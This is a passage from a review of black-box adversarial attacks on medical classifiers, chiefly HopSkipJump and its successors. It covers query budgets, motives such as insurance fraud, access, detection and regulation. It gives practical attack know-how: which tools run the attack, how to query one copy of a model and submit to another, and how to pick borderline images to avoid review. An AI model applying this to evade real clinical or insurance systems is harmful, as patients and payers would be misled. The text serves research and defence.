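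The assumptions favour the attacker, because the small gap that the binary search leaves would lower the cosines by up to about a sixth, and a curved boundary could lower them further.

By this calculation, attacking medical models that take short signals or tables of patient data should require few queries, and attacking those that take large scans should require many. A greyscale X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million values, and 100 probes would give a cosine of 0.008. But if the system shrinks the X-ray before classifying it, an attacker who knows this can search for a coarse perturbation at the smaller size and enlarge it afterwards, so the number of queries depends on the smaller size instead.

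An attack that needs few queries may still have to change the input visibly. After 20,000 queries, the median distance between the original and altered images in untargeted attacks was 1.48 on MNIST digits and 0.13 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, although a digit has only a quarter as many values. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may be harder to fool on simpler tasks. Similarly, an attack on a heartbeat classifier could find the nearest misclassified input within a few hundred queries, and that input could still be a visibly distorted heartbeat.

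### Classes, starting points and architecture

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, so comparing them gives some idea of how the number of classes affects the attack. With a ResNet and 1,000 queries, the median untargeted distance was 0.56 with 10 classes and 0.20 with 100, while the median targeted distance rose from 2.53 to 6.12. The untargeted attack was therefore easier with more classes, and the targeted one harder. One plausible reason is that an image is more likely to be near some wrong class when there are 99 of them, but any particular class is likely to be further away. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, which may account for some of the difference.

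The untargeted ImageNet figures probably understate the number of queries needed to attack a classifier that chooses between "benign" and "malignant". They come from a model with 999 wrong classes for each image, any of which would do, while the two-class model has only one, and it may be far from the original image.

The starting point also affects how many queries the attack needs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduces DPAttack, which builds its starting point from patterns in the original image, without using any queries. It divides the image into small blocks and separates each into coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does. It then adds random noise, strongest in the patterns that vary most across the image, and keeps only the sign of the resulting change to each value. Against a ResNet-50, the starting point's average L2 distance from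 the original image was 29, compared with 49 for random noise and 55 for a random image from another class. The reduction in L-infinity distance was proportionally larger, from about 0.36 to 0.08.

A better start also raised the final success rate. Against a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, DPAttack's search succeeded on 70.5% of images within 500 queries when it began from random noise. It succeeded on 85.5% with its full starting procedure, which also tries a second pattern made of coloured squares. An attacker could give HopSkipJump the same start, since it only needs to begin from an image that gets a wrong label.

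The evidence conflicts on whether model architecture affects the number of queries needed. Chen and colleagues found little difference between ResNet and the more complex DenseNet when both had the same training data. The DPAttack tests covered more designs and showed large differences. Within 50 queries, the attack succeeded on 65% of images against a RegNet but on only 18.5% against each of three newer models, ConvNeXt, SwinV2 and DeiT. Within 500 queries, the range of success rates narrowed to 62% to 91%. These models also differ in how their developers trained them, so the architecture may not be the cause.

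### Models without a usable gradient

Attacks that follow a gradient have trouble with models made of decision trees, because the output of these models stays constant over small regions and jumps at fixed thresholds. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on an extreme case, a random forest that classified digits after a filter had turned every pixel fully black or white.

The number of queries needed depended heavily on the filter's threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, a slight brightening was enough to turn a black pixel white, and after 1,000 queries about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3. With the threshold at 0.5, the attack needed 3,000 queries to bring the median distance down to 3, and 25,000 to get 99% of images within that distance. Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

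Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that testing a tree model with the wrong attack can make it look safe. Their cybersecurity data included 48 features of web addresses, used to detect phishing links, and their models included XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. Their robustness score averages a model's accuracy over perturbations from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Under ZOO, which changes one feature at a time and measures how the model's scores respond, XGBoost's robustness on the phishing data was 0.980, almost equal to its accuracy on unaltered data. Under Square Attack, which also uses the model's scores but tries random changes and keeps those that help, its robustness was 0.362.

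ZOO failed because its small changes rarely crossed a threshold. The scores did not change, so the estimated gradient was close to zero and the attack moved in a roughly random direction. HopSkipJump is less prone to this problem because its binary search finds a place where the label changes before it sends out probes, so at least some of the probes should cross a threshold.

Rajhans and Khawarev ran HopSkipJump for eight rounds of 20 probes each. They tested it on 120 records, compared with 300 for the other two attacks, because it uses so many queries. With 48 features, 20 probes would give a cosine of about 0.46 on a flat boundary, nearly as good as 100 probes on a heartbeat. Their ranking of the attacks does not measure efficiency, because the query budgets were unequal. Square Attack had 150 queries, while ZOO used 20 for every feature and 20 more at each perturbation size, which comes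 to 980 on the phishing data. The ranking is still relevant to medical models that use tables of patient data, since many of these could be tree ensembles. A high robustness score for such a model may only mean that the tester chose an attack that fails when small changes to the input leave the model's output unchanged.

### Attacks since HopSkipJump

By early 2021 HopSkipJump had several successors. In a survey that compiles the original papers' results for 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues list GeoDA, QEBA, RayS, SurFree and NonLinear-BA among the successors, and report that SurFree can produce an adversarial example for an image in 500 queries or fewer. They warn that papers on new attacks often leave out the strongest existing attacks, and that success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same access and limits.

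*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* goes further by running the newer attacks side by side with HopSkipJump. The attacks it compares work as follows:

- BounceAttack (2024) estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary from random probes, as HopSkipJump does, but uses a different rule for moving the image.
- TtBA (2025) mixes that estimated direction with the current perturbation.
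- ADBA (2025) builds on RayS, the search through combinations of plus and minus signs. RayS measures the distance to the boundary for each combination. ADBA saves queries by testing two combinations at the same distance and keeping whichever still gives a wrong label as the distance shrinks.
- DPAttack (2026) also searches for signs, but starts from the image's own patterns and flips whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign. This reduces the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image to between about 6,000 and 20,000 units.

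The table gives the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each untargeted attack succeeded against a ResNet-50, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The BounceAttack row uses a random start, and the DPAttack row uses the version that adjusts its block size to each image.

| Attack | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
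| BounceAttack | 16.0% | 18.0% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| TtBA | 7.5% | 19.0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

HopSkipJump needed a budget of 300 queries to succeed on 20% of the images. ADBA passed that level within 50 queries, about one-sixth as many, and DPAttack within 20, at most one-fifteenth as many. TtBA needed no fewer queries than HopSkipJump at that level and did better only with larger budgets. BounceAttack did no better than HopSkipJump here, but in a test against a vision transformer with an L2 limit of 5, it succeeded on 54% of images within 5,000 queries, compared with 29.5% for HopSkipJump.

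The HopSkipJump row in the newer comparison is hard to believe. In 2019, the attack's median L-infinity distance on ImageNet after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so well over half the images should have been within 0.05, but only 21% were in the newer comparison. The L2 results disagree as badly, with a 2019 median of 2.30 after 5,000 queries but only 10% of images within a distance of 5 in the newer comparison, on the same architecture. The tangent-point attack, which differs from HopSkipJump mainly in where it steps, reached 61.5% in the same test.

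The most likely cause of the gap is the batch size. HopSkipJump's usual batch of 100 probes leaves no chance of success within 100 queries, so the comparison used a batch size tuned to be fair at small budgets. If it also used a small batch for the larger budgets, the direction estimates on ImageNet would have been very poor. The run does seem to have stalled early, since half of its successes had come by about query 149 even with 5,000 queries available. The two tests also used different images and perhaps differently trained models, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

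A rougher comparison uses the 2019 figures for HopSkipJump instead. After 1,000 queries its median L-infinity distance was 0.057, so it had brought about half the images close to the 0.05 limit. ADBA got half the images under the limit within 100 queries, and DPAttack within 50. This suggests that ADBA needs about a tenth as many queries as HopSkipJump and DPAttack about a twentieth, while TtBA needs no fewer under this limit. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues warn about such comparisons across papers, so at most the order of magnitude can be trusted.

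The limit of 0.05 is loose for medical images, so it makes the newer attacks look better than they should. It allows a change of about 13 of 255 steps, and Bortsova and colleagues could see changes of under three steps on chest X-rays. In 2019, HopSkipJump's median change fell to about 4 steps after 5,000 queries and to under 2 after 20,000. Attacks limited to a few dozen queries produce a much coarser perturbation, which may be good enough if only software processes the image.

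A small number of queries was enough to attack some commercial services. DPAttack succeeded on all the test images against Google's image-labelling service, with a median of 21 queries. Under the same query limit, ADBA succeeded on 53% of them, with a median of 26.

The only medical test in the comparison used PathMNIST, a public collection of tissue images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The target was a simple fully connected network, and each attack had 50 queries per image. DPAttack succeeded on 35% of images with a fixed block size and on 29.5% when it chose the size itself, against 21% for ADBA. HopSkipJump was not tested. On ImageNet, also with 50 queries, the same two versions of DPAttack reached 51.5% and 55%, even though ImageNet images have about 64 times as many pixel values.

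## Who could attack a medical classifier, and why

For HopSkipJump to do damage in health care, an attacker has to gain from a wrong label. The attacker also has to see enough of the model's answers and put the altered file where the model's decision counts, all without anyone noticing. Each condition is plausible on its own, but it is harder to find one person who meets them all.

### Who gains from a wrong label

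Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe the possible motives in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in *Science*. Most of their examples involve money and come from the United States, where doctors and hospitals bill an insurer for each service.

A dermatologist who is paid for each mole removed earns more by removing more. If the insurer ran each photograph through a melanoma classifier before paying, a dishonest dermatologist would want the classifier to label benign moles "malignant". Finlayson and colleagues described this case in 2018. They mention a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, so the motive exists without AI.

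A drug company gains if its trial shows that tumours shrank. If a regulator let an algorithm judge the scans, the company could alter the ones taken after treatment and leave the earlier ones unchanged. The 2018 paper cites an estimate that the median cancer drug earns as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval. HopSkipJump would suit this case if the algorithm reported a category, such as "response" or "no response".

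Unlike the dermatologist, an insurer would want the classifier to miss disease. If a rule required the insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it would save money when the classifier labeled mild cases as healthy.

Some motives are less selfish. Insurers use risk scores to refuse prescriptions for opioid painkillers, and a doctor who is sure that a patient needs the drug might add whatever phrases or billing codes get the prescription approved.

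Causing a wrong diagnosis on purpose would hurt patients most, but it is the motive with the least support. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, thinks such attacks are possible but not particularly likely. He compares them to attacks on pacemakers, which had been feasible for more than a decade, though not many people seemed to want to carry them out.

Doctors and hospitals already shape what they send to insurers' software. Some bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed (upcoding). Others stay within the rules. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination, and to bill instead for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure. According to Finlayson, hospitals spend up to $99,000 per doctor per year on billing.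 This is good evidence of a motive to influence the software, but weaker evidence that anyone would alter an image, since changing the codes already works.

### Who can see the answers

The insurance example is close to the setting HopSkipJump was built for. A doctor who submits a claim learns whether the insurer will pay, but most of the clinicians Finlayson spoke to felt that they got no formal feedback on the reasons. In principle, HopSkipJump could work from "approved" and "denied" alone, without the scores that some other attacks need.

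Screening also tends to end in a yes-or-no decision. The eye classifier that Finlayson and colleagues built merges the five grades of diabetic retinopathy into two, because a clinic mainly needs to know whether to refer the patient. *When Background Matters* (2026), which attacks models that write reports from scans, asserts that outsiders can typically reach clinical systems only through an interface that returns the output, but it gives no count of products to support this.

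With a two-class product, the dermatologist also doesn't need the extra queries of a targeted attack, because the only wrong label for a benign mole is the one he wants. Chest X-ray models are more complicated, because one X-ray can show several diseases and the model may report them all. An attacker can still treat a single finding as the label and count the attack as successful whenever "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) disappears from the report. But the search doesn't keep the other findings plausible, and a strange combination might make a radiologist check the X-ray again.

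Running HopSkipJump takes little skill. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free Python library, includes the attack, and its demonstration notebook, *ART BlackBox Classifier*, uses it against a digit classifier hosted on IBM's Watson cloud service. The user writes a short function that sends an image to the service and returns the predicted digit, and the library runs the attack. The notebook prints the L2 distance and the label at the start, after 10 rounds and after 20. Someone who could write the same function for a medical service would not need to understand how the attack works, but they would need an account on that service. The notebook is also written for a user who deployed the target model themselves.

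Many medical systems are closed to outsiders. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has the model and dataset of a particular hospital. HopSkipJump needs neither, but the attacker must be able to submit images to the model and see its predictions. An outsider cannot do this if the system takes images only from the hospital's own scanners.

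This rules out most strangers but not the people with the motives above. A clinic that licenses the software can run it, and so, probably, can a drug company whose trial depends on it. Bortsova and colleagues make the same point about fraud in general, that the attacker would already be inside the health care system.

### Getting enough answers

An attacker needs to see roughly 2,500 of the model's answers to run ten rounds of HopSkipJump on a 224-by-224 colour image, which is much harder than seeing one. If each query were an insurance claim, a dermatologist would have to submit the same mole 2,500 times with tiny differences, and the insurer would notice without special software.

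Finlayson describes billing departments as finding profitable combinations of codes by luck or by trial and error. This is also a label-only search, but it is slow and spread over many patients. HopSkipJump, at least as published, would not speed it up, because the attack depends on changing values by small amounts, and a claim either contains a code or doesn't.

A more practical approach is to search on one copy of the model and submit the result to another. If the clinic has the same software as the insurer, the dermatologist can query the clinic's copy repeatedly and send the insurer a single image. This could still fail, because HopSkipJump returns an image only just on the wrong side of the boundary. A slightly different version of the software, or another round of image compression, could restore the correct label. The attacker could keep the image further from the boundary, but this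 would require a larger perturbation.

An attacker who cannot query the model can only use a transfer attack. Bortsova and colleagues studied this case, and consider black-box attacks the most realistic threat to medical image systems. They used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 patches of lymph-node tissue, and two standard architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

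The table shows the average AUC of target models pretrained on ImageNet. The target and substitute always trained on the same medical images. A lower AUC means a more successful attack.

| Substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, with ImageNet training | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, with ImageNet training | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
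| Same architecture, without ImageNet training | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, without ImageNet training | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Shared ImageNet training helped the attacker a lot on the retinal photographs, moderately on the X-rays when the architectures matched, and little or not at all on the tissue images. The attacker gained more where ImageNet training also improved the model more. It improved the retinal model most and the tissue model not at all. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that models that keep features from ImageNet end up with similar decision boundaries.

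The attack's effect also depended on the substitute's training images. Among retinal models without ImageNet training, the target's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 when the substitute was trained on the target's own training images, to 0.56 with an equal number from other patients, and to 0.75 with half that number. The attack barely affected some targets trained on a tenth of the usual data, but these were already poor models. The retinal one had an AUC of 0.61 before the attack and 0.60 after it.

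Many medical models start from a few well-known architectures trained on ImageNet, which Finlayson and colleagues list as a weakness of the field. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers use less standard designs where performance allows, rely less on public data, and publish fewer details of how they built the system. These measures are reasonable against transfer attacks but do little against HopSkipJump, which uses neither the architecture nor the training data.

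*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports higher transfer rates, but they are hard to apply to medicine. The study tested seven architectures on four collections of medical images. Transfer attacks succeeded on 53% to 95% of images for the older convolutional designs, depending on the collection, and on 84.5% to 100% for vision transformers. However, all seven models were trained on ImageNet and not on the medical tasks. Such models are likely to get most medical images wrong even without an attack, so a high error rate afterwards is weak evidence that the attack worked.

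### Whether medical images are easier to attack

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical images need only tiny changes to fool a classifier. If so, an attacker would need fewer queries and be less likely to be caught.

Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of three two-class tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. They then ran four white-box attacks, with L-infinity limits from 0.2/255 to 5/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was between 88% and 94%, and the three stronger attacks reduced it to below 0.5% on every task at a limit of 1/255. They say attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255.

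Ma and colleagues give two reasons why medical classifiers are sensitive to small changes in an image. Medical images have rich textures, so the model's output is sensitive to changes over a larger part of the image. More importantly, in their view, developers use networks designed to tell a thousand kinds of object apart for much simpler tasks. As a result, the model's error rises very steeply with small changes to each image. They plotted the error around several images and found that it rose sharply for the medical ones and stayed almost flat for the everyday ones.

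The comparison of 1/255 with 8/255 is unfair. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on their own models but took the figure for everyday photographs from another paper's targeted attacks. That difference could explain the whole gap. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance after 20,000 queries was 13 times as large for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones. The median L-infinity change for untargeted attacks was under 2/255, so everyday photographs don't always need large changes either.

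The X-ray model was also poor at telling diseased lungs from healthy ones. It labelled 94% of unaltered images correctly, but its AUC was only 0.61, meaning it ranked a diseased lung above a healthy one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Finlayson and colleagues' model for the same task had an AUC of 0.94. With a model this weak, it may be unusually easy to push an image across the decision boundary.

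More classes made the attack easier, which agrees with the CIFAR results for untargeted attacks. At a limit of 0.3/255, the simplest of the four attacks reduced accuracy to 16% for the two-class X-ray model, 10% for the three-class model and 3% for the four-class model. The models with more classes were also less accurate on unaltered images, which may explain part of the drop.

Bortsova and colleagues dispute the general claim. In their transfer attacks, perturbations became visible before they had their full effect, so they conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without full access. They add that a perturbation that works better on one kind of image may also be easier to see there. Neither group tested an attack that queries the model for labels, so their results don't settle how easily HopSkipJump could attack these systems. It should fall somewhere between transfer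 attacks and attacks with full access, since labels provide some information about the target model but much less than the gradient would.

Ghamizi and colleagues found that how easily medical images can be attacked depends on the model, the dataset and the measure of robustness. They reviewed 16 papers on attacks against chest X-ray models. All 16 relied on a single X-ray dataset, nine tested a single architecture, and only five considered anything other than a white-box attacker. Their own evaluation covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases, and some models withstood attacks. Medical images are probably neither easy nor hard to attack in general, so a hospital would learn more from testing its own model.

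### Putting the altered file into the system

HopSkipJump makes a perturbation for one image. The attacker therefore has to change the file after the camera or scanner produces it and before the model reads it.

A doctor who uploads photographs to an insurer can alter them without hacking anything. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lists three ways other attackers could interfere: altering the image before analysis, breaking into the systems that process images, and changing data as it passes between systems. The paper treats all of these as theoretical.

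Weak hospital security makes these openings more plausible. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 servers in 67 countries. Reading a file is easier than replacing it, so this is stronger evidence of careless security than of a way to attack. DICOM, the usual format for storing and sending medical images, also predates concern about such attacks. Finlayson and colleagues add that American record systems have no common way to check that a file is unchanged, and that hospitals are slow to update software. As late as 2013, most still used disease codes from 1978.

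Attackers also have an advantage with medical images because clinics capture them in fixed positions under controlled light, and the attacker alters the file afterwards. The perturbation doesn't have to work from many angles and in all weather, as it would on a road sign meant to mislead a car.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which don't require editing the image file. A patch is a small printed or digital pattern that works on any image, so a doctor could stick one to a camera lens. Patches made on a substitute model reduced accuracy to between 1% and 10% on their three tasks, while patches cut from real medical images left it between 67.5% and 92%. However, patches are easy to see, and HopSkipJump does not make them.

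### Whether anyone would notice

A clinician usually looks at the image as well, which is a serious objection to the idea that these attacks could harm patients. A small perturbation changes the model's answer without visibly changing the image. If the software reports a collapsed lung but a radiologist sees two healthy ones, the radiologist can overrule it, and the attack only makes the software look unreliable.

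The attack matters more where software decides alone. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced its first approval of an image-reading algorithm that makes a diagnosis without a clinician. An automatic check on insurance claims would be another example. But Finlayson said in 2019 that he could not find an insurer or regulator using image-reading software for approvals, so he did not consider attacks on images "that realistic today". He expected this to change once the technology was better established.

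Finlayson and colleagues argue that even when a person checks the result, the attacker can choose images on which experts disagree. If two dermatologists would differ over a mole, a reviewer has no grounds to call the label "malignant" wrong. Borderline images probably also lie closer to the model's decision boundary, so they should need smaller perturbations. The argument is convincing for an attacker who files many claims and wants a few more of them to succeed, but it doesn't apply to one who needs a clearly healthy lung to pass as diseased.

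Software may detect altered images that people miss. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the activity in their models' inner layers. The best kind separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC above 0.99 for every attack and task, whereas such detectors often stay below 0.80 against some attacks on everyday photographs. This seems to be because the perturbations drew the models' attention away from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image, which left an obvious trace.

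Those results cover 2,129 retinal images, 1,677 X-rays and only 107 skin photographs, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Ma and colleagues expect that an attack aimed at the diseased region might fool both the classifier and the detector. HopSkipJump may also be harder to detect than the attacks they tested. Those attacks keep altering an image to make the classifier more confident in a wrong answer, while HopSkipJump stops at the decision boundary, where the classifier's inner layers might respond much as they do to a real borderline case.

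The dermatologist could commit fraud more simply by sending a photograph of someone else's melanoma instead of altering one of a benign mole. This requires no queries or software, and it would also fool a human reviewer.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that insurers could catch swapped images, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search its records for the same person under another name. A small perturbation leaves the identifying features intact. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues therefore expect an arms race in which fraudsters swap photographs first and turn to perturbations only after insurers start checking identities. On this account, HopSkipJump would appeal to fraudsters only once those checks are in place.

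Finlayson adds that doctors who would never submit another patient's image might be comfortable with subtler steps, such as rotating a photograph or choosing the most favourable of several. That argument works for rotations, since a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, but not for HopSkipJump. According to the *Science* article, adding calculated noise to an image would be overt fraud, so a doctor who hesitates to swap a file should hesitate here too. Choosing among ten honest photographs carries far less legal risk and may often be enough.

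### Recorded cases and what regulators require

In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context". The FDA had first approved a diagnostic system that works without a clinician less than a year earlier, so there had been few targets. Their statement does not cover the years since. A successful attack would also be hard to detect, because the altered image looks normal and the wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake.

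The same article considers whether to act before any harm appears. Early rules could make systems safer, but they could also write a mistaken idea of the threat into law and slow down useful tools. The article rejects a ban on vulnerable algorithms, which might do patients more harm than good, and favours modest steps such as a way to check whether a file has changed since capture.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, a category meant to include many medical devices, to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and for some systems not until August 2028. In the United States, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled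 devices lists model evasion among the cybersecurity threats that manufacturers should consider, but FDA guidance is not binding.

The European wording about unauthorised third parties describes a hacker better than it describes the people with the clearest motives to attack. A dermatologist who uploads a photograph to an insurer, or a company that submits its own trial scans, is authorised to use the system.

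## What happened when medical classifiers were attacked

Researchers have run HopSkipJump on models that read heart recordings, vital signs and intensive-care records. In each case, they had trained the model themselves and could query it without limit. The results therefore show what the attack can do to this kind of model, but not whether anyone could do the same to a product used in a hospital.

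### Heart recordings

Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, attacked a network that classifies electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The design, which Hannun and colleagues published in 2019, has 16 blocks of two convolutional layers each and uses only the raw recording. Nemoto and colleagues built a copy from the public code, using recordings from a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet, an archive of medical signals. The copy sorted recordings into four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythm disorders, and too noisy to read. It was right about 91% of the time.

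The experiment used the targeted L2 version of the attack. Each run used two randomly drawn recordings that the network had labelled differently. One was the original, and the other was the starting point, whose label was the target. The first batch had 100 probes, and the attack stopped before any round that would have exceeded the query budget. The experiment used about 100 pairs for each of four budgets.

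| Query budget | Pairs reported | Mean L2 distance | Median | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 53.3 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 43.9 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

The median more than halves between the smallest budget and the largest, so extra queries probably helped, but it's hard to say how much because each budget was tested on different recordings. The mean is the same at 2,500 and 5,000 queries, either because the additional queries achieved little or because the second batch happened to have harder pairs. The batch at 10,000 queries has only 19 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its mean is nearly twice its median, so a few attacks must have ended very far from the original. Testing the same pairs at all four budgets would have avoided differences between batches.

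Progress should be slow with inputs this long. A typical recording in this collection lasts 30 seconds at 300 readings a second, so it has 9,000 values. By the flat-boundary calculation used earlier for images, 100 probes give a direction with a cosine of only about 0.08. If the batches grew as Chen and colleagues recommend, 2,500 queries allowed about 10 rounds and 15,000 allowed about 35.

The random starting points can't have helped either, because the heartbeats in two recordings don't line up, so a blend of the two contains both sets of beats. Nemoto and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that some recordings of the target class may be better places to start and that some rhythm disorders may be easier targets than others.

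It is also hard to tell how visible these changes are. A distance of 19.7 across 9,000 values is a root-mean-square change of about 0.21 per value, but the paper gives no unit for comparing this with the height of a heartbeat. Nemoto and colleagues judged the altered recordings by eye and found the closest ones from the two larger budgets practically indistinguishable from the originals. One of these changed label from "other arrhythmia" to normal, and the other from "too noisy" to normal. The median examples from the larger budgets had slight noise that a viewer would probably miss without the original alongside. Those from the smaller budgets had changes that were noticeable when viewed beside the originals.

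Nemoto and colleagues were unsure whether changes with distances above 10 would go unnoticed without the original for comparison. Every median in the table is well above 10, so their conclusion that an attacker with thousands of queries will be able to make an indistinguishable ECG rests on the best cases rather than typical ones. Those cases are enough for an attacker who can choose among 92 recordings, but not for one who needs to change the result for a particular patient.

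No cardiologist reviewed the recordings, though the paper recommends that a panel do so. Cardiologists recognise atrial fibrillation partly by the absence of a small wave before each beat, so noise that looks harmless to a layperson might matter to them. Some of the original recordings may also have been mislabelled, since the researchers chose pairs by the network's labels and the network was wrong about 9% of the time.

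### Vital signs from several devices

Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, attacked a simulated monitoring system that combines readings from eight medical devices, such as a glucose meter, a pulse oximeter and a sleep tracker. The system turned ten vital signs into 15 values and assigned each record to one of eleven states. Five were conditions such as high blood pressure, and the other six were called activities, although they included heart attack and stroke as well as walking and sleeping. The data had 17,000 records, 30% of them used for testing.

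The table shows the drop in accuracy from untargeted attacks and the success rate of targeted ones. The fast gradient method is a white-box attack that takes a step along the model's gradient. ZOO is the score-based attack that did badly against trees in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests.

| Attack | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy drop | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Decision tree | 90.16% | 32.27 | 15.68% |
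| HopSkipJump | Neural network | 85.14% | 24.14 | 20.43% |
| Fast gradient method | Logistic regression | 88.11% | 3.02 | 0.26% |
| ZOO | Random forest | 90.21% | 12.29 | 8.22% |

If the drops are percentage points, as they seem to be, the decision tree was right about 58% of the time under HopSkipJump. The attack did the most damage of those in the table, but each attack was tested on a different model, so it isn't necessarily the strongest. The baselines are also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives different accuracies before any attack, 91.42% for the neural network and 95.37% for the random forest, with no explanation for the discrepancy.

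Newaz and colleagues list HopSkipJump among their white-box attacks, even though they describe it as decision-based and it needs only the model's predicted labels. The category fits the attacker they assume, who knows the model and its training data, but the algorithm doesn't use that knowledge. A reader might wrongly conclude from the category that keeping the model secret would stop the attack.

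The low rate of targeted success is odd, because HopSkipJump keeps the target label once it has a starting point with that label. It should therefore fail only if it finds no such starting point or if the final change exceeds the attacker's limit. The paper doesn't specify which happened. A program that searches for a starting point by trying random values, as Holistic AI's version does, could easily miss one particular state out of eleven.

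A separate test limited how far the attacker could change each reading. With a limit of 10%, targeted HopSkipJump never succeeded. Removing devices from the system also made attacks less effective. Without the glucose, oxygen and heart-rate devices, HopSkipJump was the most successful attack, but it succeeded only 8.23% of the time.

The larger weakness is that the readings came from separate public databases, including one of synthetic fetal heart recordings, so it seems unlikely that any one patient supplied a full set. In a real patient, heart rate, breathing and oxygen level affect one another. Newaz and colleagues limited the change to each reading but do not describe checking whether the altered readings were still plausible together.

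### Records that have to stay medically possible

An X-ray still looks like an X-ray after a small change to every pixel, but a small change to every value in a patient record can produce a patient who could not exist. A simple program could reject such a record even if it wasn't designed to detect adversarial examples.

HopSkipJump's first step is a binary search that blends two patient records, and the result may describe an impossible patient. Suppose one patient is 1.60 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms, with a body mass index (BMI) of 23.4, and another is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 120 kilograms, with a BMI of 33.2. The record halfway between them has a height of 1.75 metres, a weight of 90 kilograms and a BMI of 28.3, but the correct BMI for that height and weight is 29.4. If only one of the patients is pregnant, the blended record also has a pregnancy value of 0.5. Rounding that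 value to 0 or 1 makes it valid but erases the tiny changes the attack makes to it to find its direction.

One way to keep altered records medically plausible is to build medical rules into the attack. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, used 247 such rules in white-box attacks. The target system chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Under the rules, a pregnant patient must be female and between 15 and 50 years old, and a patient with diabetes must have raised glucose. When an altered record breaks a rule, the program moves the offending value back into the permitted range and checks again. If this doesn't fix the record, the program looks for the nearest one that satisfies every rule. Liu reports that 97.6% of the altered records were clinically plausible by this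 standard, and that the attacks succeeded between 33.08% and 64.70% of the time, depending on the method.

Some of the rules would reject real patients. One caps systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, at 140 for anyone under 60, although many of them have higher readings. Another requires patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to have smoked or been exposed to harmful substances at work, which isn't true of all of them. Rules this strict forbid changes that a doctor wouldn't question, so the attacks may look harder than they are.

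In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) learned the relationships from data instead, and tested HopSkipJump. Their medical dataset had 83,978 intensive-care patients, 7,915 of whom died there. Each record had 74 values, and a domain expert judged that an attacker could plausibly change 45 of them. The researchers trained four kinds of tree-based model to predict death, which were 77% to 80% accurate.

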